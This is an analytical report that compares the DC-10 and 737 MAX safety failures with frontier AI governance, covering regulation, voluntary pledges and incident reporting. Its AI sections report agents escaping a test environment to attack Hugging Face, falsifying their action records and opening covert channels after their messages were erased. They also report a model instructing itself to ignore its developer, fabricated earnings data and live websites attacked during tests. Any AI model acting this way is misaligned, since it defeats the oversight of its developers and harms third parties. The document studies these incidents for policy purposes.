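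Negotiators reached a final agreement on the bill on 7 December 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) explains that routine and training flights would no longer qualify for the military exemption, and that auditors would check how agencies used it. Aircraft already required to broadcast their position would have to carry a receiver by 31 December 2031, according to Corry's *USA lawmakers push ADS-B In collision-avoidance mandate toward 2031* (2026). The Associated Press's *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported that Congress was ready to vote, but the bill was not yet law. If it passes, the deadline will fall almost seven years after the Washington collision and 23 years after the NTSB first recommended the equipment.

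## Aircraft makers racing a rival: the DC-10 and the 737 MAX

A new airliner costs billions of dollars to develop, and its maker must sell hundreds to recover that cost. Losing one large order to a rival can decide whether the project is profitable. Critics have blamed this pressure for the crash of a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 near Paris in 1974, which killed 346 people, and for two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, which together also killed 346. But Lockheed and Airbus were competing for sales too, and neither company's rival aircraft crashed for a similar reason.

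### The contest with Lockheed

Around 1970, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed were both developing three-engined wide-body jets for the same airlines. Boeing's larger 747 was already established, and Fielder's *DC-10 Case* explains that the market had room for only one more manufacturer. The loser would have to withdraw at great cost. The DC-10 entered service in August 1971, about eight months before Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, which fell behind when its engine supplier, Rolls-Royce, went bankrupt. The DC-10 outsold the TriStar, and Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s.

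### A door that looked locked

The DC-10's cargo doors opened outwards, so the air pressure inside the aircraft pushed them open instead of holding them shut. To close the rear door, a ground worker first used an electric motor to turn four hooks around rollers on the door sill. If the hooks turned far enough, pressure could not force them back. The worker then pulled down a lever, which slid a locking pin behind each hook and closed a small vent in the door. If the hooks had not turned far enough, the pins were supposed to jam, leaving the vent open so that the aircraft could not build up pressure.

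The linkage was too flexible for this to work reliably. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973) describes a test in which a force of about 120 pounds on the lever bent the linkage enough to close the vent with the pins out of place. This bending could also turn off the cockpit warning light. Cabin pressure then pushed through the half-turned hooks onto two bolts, which the manufacturer estimated would break at a pressure difference of about 4.5 pounds per square inch.

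The floor was the second weakness. If the door came off, the cargo hold lost its air immediately while the cabin above was still pressurised. A difference of 4.5 pounds per square inch puts 648 pounds on every square foot of floor, far more than the weight of passengers and seats. The tail's control cables ran through the floor beams, so a collapsing floor could leave the pilots unable to steer. According to Fielder, a floor strong enough to withstand that load would have been too heavy to be economical. Vents between the cabin and the hold could have reduced the load by letting cabin air flow into the hold.

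### Windsor and the gentleman's agreement

On 12 June 1972, a worker in Detroit had trouble closing the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 and forced the lever down with his knee. The door blew off at 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. Part of the floor collapsed, jamming the rudder and cutting off the controls of the tail engine. The captain, Bryce McCormick, had worried about the aircraft's lack of a manual backup and had practised in a simulator how to steer it with engine power, according to Air & Space's *A Tale of Two DC-10s*. He landed safely, and 11 of the 67 people on board had minor injuries.

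Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that a DC-10 door had blown off during certification tests in 1970, and that FAA inspectors knew about it. Three airlines had also reported faulty latch motors. Two weeks before the Windsor accident, McDonnell Douglas recommended heavier wiring for the motors in a service bulletin. Airlines were free to ignore a service bulletin, unlike an airworthiness directive, which is a public FAA order with the force of law.

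The FAA drafted a directive after Windsor but never issued it. Its head, John Shaffer, instead made a "gentleman's agreement" with McDonnell Douglas to let the company fix the door through service bulletins. Fielder argues that a directive would have helped Lockheed by drawing attention to the problem, and that the FAA then had a duty to promote aviation as well as keep it safe. McDonnell Douglas never officially explained why it opposed a directive, but Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* also suggests that the company wanted to avoid bad publicity. Shaffer maintained that a bulletin was just as effective, but according to congressional records, several aircraft still lacked the changes eight months later.

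The most specific warning came from Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that made the doors. In a memo of 27 June 1972, he wrote that DC-10 cargo doors would inevitably come open over the next twenty years, and that he expected this usually to destroy the aircraft. He wanted Convair to press McDonnell Douglas for a better solution, but Convair never passed on the warning. His managers had a financial reason not to, because the contract required Convair to object to the design early or pay for later changes itself, and finished DC-10s were already leaving the factory.

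The commercial pressure on Convair came from its customer, since Convair had no competitor in this dispute. The contract was meant to make Convair, as the subcontractor, raise problems early, but it penalized the company for discovering them late.

### The Paris crash

After the Windsor accident, the NTSB recommended a lock that nobody could close with the pins out of place, and vents to relieve the pressure on the floor. When the FAA doubted that complete venting was feasible, the NTSB replied in February 1973 that partial venting could still prevent a total collapse. The FAA required neither change before the next accident.

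On 3 March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris for London, unusually full because of a strike at British Airways. Its rear cargo door came off at about 11,000 feet. The cabin floor collapsed and cut the control cables, and the aircraft crashed 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people on board. The worker who had closed the door noticed nothing wrong. The door had a window for checking that its locking pins were in place, but nobody had looked through it, and it was too small to show the pins clearly.

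The factory's records listed all the recommended changes to this aircraft as complete, but McDonnell Douglas had left out a metal plate that would have stopped anyone from forcing the lever. The FAA therefore considers it unclear whether a binding directive would have prevented the crash. The false record might have misled an inspector too. But a directive would have made the danger widely known, and someone might have checked the work more carefully. Floor vents could have saved the aircraft even after the door failed.

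| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 May 1972 | Bulletin recommends heavier wiring for the latch motors |
| 12 June 1972 | Windsor accident |
| 19 June and 3 July 1972 | Bulletins recommend inspection windows and the metal plate |
| 6 July 1972 | NTSB recommends a better lock and floor vents |
| 3 March 1974 | Paris crash |
| 6 March 1974 | FAA makes the three bulletins compulsory |
| 22 March 1974 | FAA requires a redesigned lock |
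| 1975 | FAA orders stronger or better-vented floors on all wide-body jets |

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974) confirms that the order of 6 March was the FAA's first mandatory action on the door, and notes that all three bulletins predated the NTSB's recommendations of 6 July 1972. Even these changes did not fully meet the NTSB's recommendation, but the redesigned lock did, because the vent physically could not be closed until the pins were engaged.

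The FAA later changed its design rules to require pressurised aircraft to withstand a sudden hole of up to 20 square feet, depending on the size of the fuselage. The hole's area in square feet is *H* = *P* × *A*, where *A* is the fuselage's cross-sectional area in square feet and *P* is *A*/6,240 + 0.024. The DC-10's cross-section was about 306 square feet, which gives a hole of about 22 square feet, so the 20-square-foot limit applies. The door that came off near Paris was roughly that size.

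### The order that changed Boeing's plans

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its popular A320 with new engines expected to burn about 15% less fuel. By the following summer it had more than 1,000 orders and commitments. Boeing's competing 737 dated from the 1960s. The company was considering replacing it with an entirely new aircraft, which would not have been ready until about the end of the decade.

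American Airlines, long a Boeing customer, forced Boeing to decide in July 2011, when it announced an order for 260 aircraft from the Airbus A320 family and 200 from Boeing. The Boeing order included 100 of a re-engined 737 that the company had not yet formally launched. Boeing's board approved that aircraft, the 737 MAX, about six weeks later. Updating the 737 was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and airlines that already flew the 737 could keep much of their equipment and training.

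A major selling point of the MAX was that pilots who already flew the previous 737 would need only a short computer course, provided the FAA accepted that the two planes were similar enough. Simulator sessions would take pilots away from paid flights and require expensive machines that were in short supply. When Southwest Airlines ordered 150 MAXs in December 2011, Boeing agreed to take $1 million off the price of each plane, or $150 million for the whole order, if the FAA required simulator training.

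Southwest was therefore rewarding Boeing for avoiding training that might have made passengers safer. The airline may have believed that no extra training was necessary, but the contract gave Boeing a reason to present any new feature as unimportant.

### How MCAS worked

The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and higher than those on earlier 737s. When the nose was high, they produced extra lift, which made it too easy for the pilot to raise the nose further. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

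The first version of MCAS operated only in sharp, high-speed manoeuvres. It needed signals of both strong acceleration and a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and it could turn the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, removed the acceleration requirement at those speeds, and allowed it to turn the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. It could also operate again five seconds after the pilot corrected the movement.

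The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic.

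The main investigation of these decisions is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after reviewing about 600,000 pages of records. It reports that in 2013 Boeing employees proposed playing down MCAS by presenting it to outsiders as part of an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. Boeing later persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA staff who decided on training did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful.

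Key people inside Boeing also lacked information about MCAS. The committee found that the MAX's chief engineer had approved it without fully understanding it. Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot who had asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual, learned only later that it operated at low speed. Prosecutors charged him with fraud for not correcting what he had told the FAA, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

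### Boeing employees who certified for the FAA

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to manufacturers' employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 people did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 supervised them. The engineers who approved designs for the FAA were experts in the aircraft, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions.

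In 2015 one of these engineers asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. It was, but Boeing did not change the design in response or raise the concern with the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing engineers with this authority who replied said they had felt undue pressure. The survey shows that the engineers' independence was in doubt before either crash, though not how often pressure changed a decision.

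The FAA had delegated certification work to manufacturers before, and most aircraft certified this way were safe. Delegation failed with the MAX partly because the FAA handed decisions about MCAS to Boeing without understanding what the system could do. Neither the FAA nor Boeing accepted that the MAX had broken certification rules. The committee argued that if they were right, the rules were inadequate.

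### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX flying to Jakarta. A mechanic had installed a refurbished sensor before the flight, and it was giving false readings. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, which saved the flight. After landing, the captain reported several warnings but not that the crew had used the cutoff switches.

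The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. MCAS activated more than 20 times before it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Lion Air was partly to blame. Photographs that supposedly documented the sensor's installation showed another aircraft, and the previous crew had not reported the most useful information. But the captain and first officer each had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, so inexperience is a poor explanation for the crash.

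About a week later, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the problem. The order did not mention MCAS. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It still allowed flights to continue while Boeing changed the software, because it assumed that pilots who had read the instructions would almost always respond correctly.

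On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa and one of its sensors failed. MCAS activated four times during the six-minute flight. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser, as instructed, but could not move it by hand at such high speed. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so.

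### Was rivalry the cause?

Competition clearly affected both companies' choices. Without the A320neo, Boeing might have built a new aircraft that did not need MCAS, and without the TriStar, McDonnell Douglas would have had less to fear from a public order. But the rivals' records show that this pressure did not have to end in a crash.

Lockheed was behind, so it had at least as much reason to hurry. But Fielder points out that its TriStar had four separate hydraulic systems, one with a valve that could stop a leak. The DC-10 had three and no such valve, and in 1989 a DC-10 lost all three systems when its tail engine broke apart over Iowa. The comparison has limits, because the FAA's 1975 order on floors also applied to the TriStar, the 747 and Airbus's A300. All four makers had accepted a similar weakness in their floors, although only McDonnell Douglas had seen it nearly destroy an aircraft.

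Airbus also updated an old design to compete with Boeing for the same orders. The A320 had more room under its wings for large engines, and its flight computers compared readings from three angle-of-attack sensors. This comparison failed in November 2014, when two sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in the same position. Because their readings matched, the computers relied on them and pushed the nose down. The crew regained control by switching off part of the system, and about a month later European regulators issued an emergency order telling all A320-family pilots how to do the same. After the first MAX crash, by contrast, Boeing and the FAA were slow to explain the system that had caused it.

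Manufacturers can also be slow to fix safety problems without an intense race for sales, because repairs cost money and embarrass them regardless. In 1989 a cargo door came off a United Airlines 747 near Hawaii, and nine passengers were thrown out and died. The 747 had no direct rival of its size, yet the NTSB found that Boeing and the FAA had failed to act promptly after a similar incident on a Pan Am 747 two years earlier.

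Three other conditions made commercial pressure dangerous to passengers. The first was secrecy. McDonnell Douglas told only a few customers about the door problem, and Boeing did not tell airlines and pilots about MCAS. An airline that knew about the risk could have demanded a repair or bought from the competitor, and rivalry might then have made these aircraft safer.

Weak oversight mattered too, because the FAA had the authority to intervene in both cases. It wrote the DC-10 order but chose not to issue it. On the MAX, it delegated so much of the work that its own staff did not know what to ask.

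The cost of retraining, which was specific to the MAX, helps explain why Boeing rejected even cheap improvements. The aircraft already carried a second sensor, and the version of MCAS on Boeing's military tanker compared readings from two. A Boeing engineer also proposed a system that would use other measurements to detect a faulty sensor. According to the House committee, managers rejected it because of its cost and its possible effect on training.

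Cutting corners was probably a bad gamble even for Boeing. Avoiding simulator training saved it $150 million on the Southwest order. In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it $18.6 billion. On those figures, hiding MCAS would be profitable only if it raised the chance of such a grounding by less than 0.8 percentage points (150 ÷ 18,600). Savings on other orders would raise that threshold. But managers who believed that pilots could easily handle an MCAS failure would have put the risk close to zero. Competition with Airbus made that belief convenient, and delegated certification gave outsiders few chances to correct it.

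### What the crashes cost Boeing

The $18.6 billion included $8.3 billion in compensation to airlines, and the rest came from stopping and slowing production. Boeing also lost ground to Airbus. Each company delivered about 800 aircraft in 2018, but in 2019 Boeing delivered 380 and Airbus 863. Market discipline was severe, but it came only after 346 people had died and governments had grounded the aircraft.

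The criminal penalties were much smaller. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed to drop the case after three years if the company met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a $243.6 million fine.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing workers had failed to replace the bolts that held it. A few months later the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In May 2025 the department instead agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the families.

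The judge dismissed the case that November at the government's request, although he disagreed with the decision (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*). Unless a higher court revives the case, Boeing will avoid a criminal conviction. The families' civil cases have lasted longer. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes preparations for a third federal jury trial in Illinois over damages from the Ethiopian crash.

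### New certification rules and continuing supervision

Congress changed the certification law in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve the company employees who certify on its behalf, and companies face penalties if they interfere with those employees' work. The FAA must also check assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates decisions about critical new features. Congress had already dealt with one problem from the DC-10 case when it removed the promotion of air travel from the FAA's main duties in 1996.

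The MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and cannot overpower the pilot. The FAA also required the simulator training that Boeing had spent years trying to avoid.

Supervision became stricter again after the panel blew out in 2024. The FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, then raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. In 2019 it had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAXs, but since September 2025 Boeing and the FAA have issued them in alternate weeks. In 2025 the FAA also gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its wider authority to certify designs, so delegation has continued despite the reforms.

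Competition with Airbus also affected the new law, which required a modern crew-alerting system on any airliner certified after December 2022. The 737 lacked such a system, and Boeing had not finished certifying the smallest and largest versions of the MAX. Boeing said that different cockpits within the same family would make training harder, and suggested that it might cancel the largest version, which was meant to compete with Airbus's A321neo. Congress exempted both versions just before the deadline. In return, Boeing must equip the whole MAX fleet with a further check on the angle sensors, similar to the one its managers had rejected.

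## What the record suggests for frontier AI developers

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, wants the US government to regulate the most powerful AI models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy depends on but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. The comparison is useful, but it fits some of the pressures on AI developers much better than others.

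### Regulating AI like aircraft

Amodei's proposal would require a qualified outside body to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated research that could make those dangers arrive sooner. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable.

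A regulator of AI could copy the rules for cars or those for aircraft. American carmakers certify their own cars and can sell them without government permission, while aircraft makers need the FAA's approval first. As of late 2026, AI developers face lighter regulation than either industry. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

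Amodei would let either a government agency or authorised private organisations do the testing. The 737 MAX is a warning about the private option, because the engineers who certified it for the FAA depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. Outside testers would be more independent than those engineers, but perhaps not by much if developers choose them and pay their fees. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent.

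The institute was reviewing a weaker proposal, in which a federal AI testing centre, CAISI, must evaluate each model before release but cannot block the release. If the centre misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway, so an understaffed centre would make little difference. But the power to block a release is not enough on its own, because a regulator might not use it. The FAA could have ordered repairs to the DC-10's cargo door after the Windsor accident, but it made a gentleman's agreement instead.

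In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026) writes that OpenAI is also pushing for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Companies have good reason to want a mandate when a rival's accident could hurt them, but large companies may also welcome rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. Their support is weak evidence that a particular rule is good.

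Will Hunt's 2020 study of AI in aviation is more encouraging about competition, since it found a slow race to the top. But aviation companies already needed the FAA's approval for safety-critical equipment. The result might be quite different in an industry where companies can release products as soon as they are ready.

### Does rivalry push developers towards safety?

Anthropic has long argued that it can start a race to the top by staying near the front of the field while marketing itself on safety.

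Competition does work this way for some faults. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had made up earnings data when it could not find the real figures (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A bank that pays for financial analysis cares a great deal about this and will switch to a competitor whose model does it less. The bank is like someone who paid extra for an airbag in 1990, because in both cases the safety feature protects the buyer.

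The record is less impressive for precautions that customers don't notice. Anthropic often cites its safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will watch for and how it will respond. Meta published its own 17 months later. That would be quick for a carmaker, but it is more than a third of the four years that Amodei writes AI took to go from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading developers. A published framework also shows only what a company intends to do.

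Even if competition improves safety quickly, some companies may lag behind. Fiat Chrysler left automatic braking off most of its vehicles for years while several rivals made it standard. Those cars mainly endangered their owners and the traffic around them, but one careless AI developer could cause harm on a much larger scale, even if the industry's average safety improved.

Customers also cannot reward a developer for controlling a model that isn't for sale. The worst AI incident of 2026, an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company, was carried out mostly by an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

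### Comparing models in public

Customers could more easily reward safety if they could compare the safety of models, as crash-test ratings let them do with cars. An outside tester could give every model the same tasks, count how often each one cheats or conceals a mistake, and publish the results.

Such scores might well affect sales. IIHS's safety award raised a car's sales by about 11%, and a business that hands its work to AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) has at least as much reason to care whether they cheat as a car buyer has to care about safety.

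Building to the test could be a worse problem for AI than it was for cars. Toyota made the RAV4 stronger on the side that IIHS tested, and that side did protect the driver better. A developer that trains a model on the tester's tasks might teach it to behave well only in those tasks. Short tests can also miss some behaviour. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains that some behaviour appears only over time, when a model has a long-term goal, conflicting instructions or access to tools. Researchers also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but future models may learn to leave things out of it.

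Writing new scenarios costs AI testers much less than changing a crash test costs IIHS, which needs a new barrier, new dummies and a supply of expensive cars each time. AI testers can also keep some scenarios secret. Carmakers could fairly complain about surprise crash tests because they need years to redesign a car, but an AI developer has a weaker case for advance notice of a test for cheating.

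### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. They cover internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight.

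The accord had no dates until 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company then agreed to form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

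The carmakers' 2016 promise on automatic braking is the obvious comparison, because all 20 companies kept it:

| | Braking pledge, 2016 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | 20 carmakers with over 99% of the US market | Six AI and chip companies |
| Main target | 95% of cars with brakes that pass a set test | Safety teams, audits, board reviews and internal standards |
| Time allowed | Six years for most vehicles | About one month for the first steps, two for the rest |
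| Checks | Yearly percentages, published for each company | External auditors, with no date by which they must finish |
| Legal penalty | None | None |

The AI companies are moving faster than the carmakers did, but their promises are much harder to check. Under the braking pledge, anyone could see in 2020 that GM had reached 47% and Toyota 97%. An AI company can truthfully report that it has a safety team, an auditor and a set of standards, even if the standards are weak. The accord would be more like the braking pledge if the auditors tested every company against the same standard and published the results.

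The threat of regulation helped make carmakers keep their promise, and AI developers face some threat of it too. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules. But the accord could also delay such rules. NHTSA did not propose a braking standard until seven years after the carmakers' pledge, perhaps because the pledge made one seem less urgent.

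### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, some escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 took part in the attack, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The agents got around the barriers separating them from the internet and from one another. Some falsified the records of their actions.

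Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns against OpenAI's conduct, writes that OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible for the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. The group adds that agents had been exchanging messages on an internal system since 12 May. OpenAI erased the messages in early July, and the agents found another channel three days later. This unapproved communication was itself a near miss, and it began about two months before the break-in.

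Other developers might have checked their own test environments if they had heard about it. Six weeks before TWA Flight 514 crashed, United knew that pilots could misread the approach to Dulles, but it had no routine way to tell TWA. In 2026, AI developers also largely lacked a routine way to warn each other about safety problems.

### What the law makes developers report

OpenAI may have had no duty to report the attack, because American law had not anticipated anything like it. California officials said it did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by the AI policy research group GovAI.

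California's law, SB 53, has four categories of reportable incident. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. A third category covers catastrophes that cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The last covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which is hard to judge. An aviation law written this way would not have covered the DC-10 accident at Windsor, because it caused only minor injuries.

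| Rule or promise | What it covers | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The four categories above | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State officials |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State officials |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 5 days for breaches, 15 for other harm | EU and national regulators |
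| OpenAI's own policy | Misbehaviour by its models | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | The public |

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the source for the state deadlines, finds that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition of a reportable incident. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours makes no difference for an incident that a company doesn't have to report.

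OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the European Union's AI Office, which considered the report insufficient and opened an investigation. But even the European duty to report such attacks is uncertain. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its physical, legal or environmental harm, and the attack may have caused none of these. The European Commission interprets the term to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but its interpretation isn't binding. LawAI notes that OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords.

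OpenAI announced its own disclosure policy on 16 September, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, and can appeal to senior leaders if they disagree with a decision to keep it private. The company published six cases at the same time, including one in which an unreleased model had written notes to itself with instructions to ignore its developer's messages.

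A researcher at OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* qualifies a similar statement by noting that OpenAI had already signed the European code, which sets reporting deadlines. But reports under the code go to regulators, and the code does not clearly cover misbehaviour that causes neither a security breach nor measurable harm. OpenAI's policy fills a gap, although the company can change it at any time.

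Voluntary disclosure has been uneven. When an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company waited a month before emailing a general public inbox, and later apologised. Google took nearly two months to acknowledge that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked. In such cases, a company decides whether to publish bad news about itself while its rivals may be withholding theirs.

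### Building an equivalent of NASA's reporting system

The US government has also begun to ask for reports of near misses. In October 2026 three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on what they call control incidents, in which an AI agent breaks through its operator's safeguards without anyone telling it to. The guidance also covers events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A case from the same month shows why a broad definition is useful. Anthropic disclosed that a model had been practising on a copy of a government form, and when the copy failed to load, it found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The government processed none of them, but a model that mistakes a live website for a test could do more damage elsewhere.

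Hoefer also describes the main obstacle to candid reporting, which is legal risk. A report that states what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it helps other developers prevent a repeat, but it also helps anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company. Pilots had a similar worry until the FAA let them report to NASA instead and waived some penalties.

A group of companies has proposed something similar for AI, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who once reported his own flying mistake to NASA, says the comparison with aviation is sound. But he thinks the plan has no equivalent of NASA, because the participating organisations would run the exchange and governments could only observe. He wants individual reports to stay confidential but the lessons to be public, because people also build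 AI outside the member companies.

A reader replied that lawmakers would be reluctant to give AI companies immunity after so many escapes. He also pointed out that air traffic controllers can follow an aircraft on radar even if its pilot reports nothing, while usually only the developer has the records of what its agents did.

Both points are good, but the immunity that pilots get is narrower than the objection assumes, since it excludes accidents and crimes. A similar rule for AI could protect a company that promptly reported the secret message board, while leaving it fully liable for the break-in at Hugging Face. GovAI recommends trying such protection on a small scale. Because AI has no equivalent of radar, it also recommends that the law specify which records developers must keep and require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses.

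GovAI also recommends requiring developers to plan how to fix each failure, and having someone check that they fixed it. The 2025 collision near Washington suggests this may matter more than any of the recommendations above, because controllers had told the FAA which helicopter route was dangerous and the FAA left it open.

Another flaw in California's law is that state officials may share a report with other parts of government, but not with other developers whose models could fail in the same way. LawAI proposes letting officials send those developers confidential alerts. This would cost very little, and United lacked a roughly similar way to warn other airlines in 1974.

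### Slowing down together

Some developers want to cooperate on testing as well as reports. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision.

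*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests that AI companies could jointly own an insurer that enforces safety standards, reviews incidents and pools safety research. Insurers did a lot for car safety by funding crash tests and fighting for airbags in court, but they did not belong to the carmakers. A jointly owned insurer would be policing its own owners, although each owner would have a financial reason to stop the others from causing an expensive disaster.

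In September 2026 Amodei went further and called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk soon said they supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to make a slowdown possible.

Competition law could limit how far AI developers can cooperate on safety. The 1969 settlement over pollution controls let carmakers share test methods and basic research, but did not let them agree on when to install the controls. By that standard, a shared body for testing AI models looks acceptable, but an agreement to delay the next model looks risky. Developers could argue that their delay would protect the public, whereas the carmakers' alleged delay harmed it. But the European Commission punished the carmakers' diesel agreement without having to prove any harm,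 so developers would be unwise to rely on that argument. A law that set the same pace for every developer would avoid this problem, though critics worry that it would mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

### When rivals slow down without a law

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a law requiring it. In the model, each company chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate that is slower than full speed. Whenever the more capable company is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits.

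Suppose the two companies are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. They can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. If the risk is constant while they race, each company's expected profit, as a multiple of what it now earns in a year, is:

- 1/(*r* − *m* + *λ*) if both race
- 1/(*r* − *gm*) if both pace themselves

Here *r* is the rate at which a company discounts future profit, *m* is how fast profits grow when both race, *λ* is the yearly risk of disaster, and *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. Take invented values of 15% for *r*, 10% for *m* and 0.4 for *g*:

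| Yearly risk of disaster while racing | Value of racing | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 9.1 |
| 6% | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 8% | 7.7 | 9.1 |

Pacing is better for both companies only when the risk exceeds (1 − *g*)*m*, which is 6% here. Below that level, they race because they gain more by racing.

Companies may race even above that level of risk. Fudenberg and Koh find a middle range of risk in which racing and pacing are both stable, because the risk depends on whichever company is ahead. A company that pauses while an equally capable rival races gives up profit without making anyone safer. At still higher levels of risk, racing is no longer stable, because a company with a lead can reduce the danger by waiting for its rival to catch up and is better off doing so.

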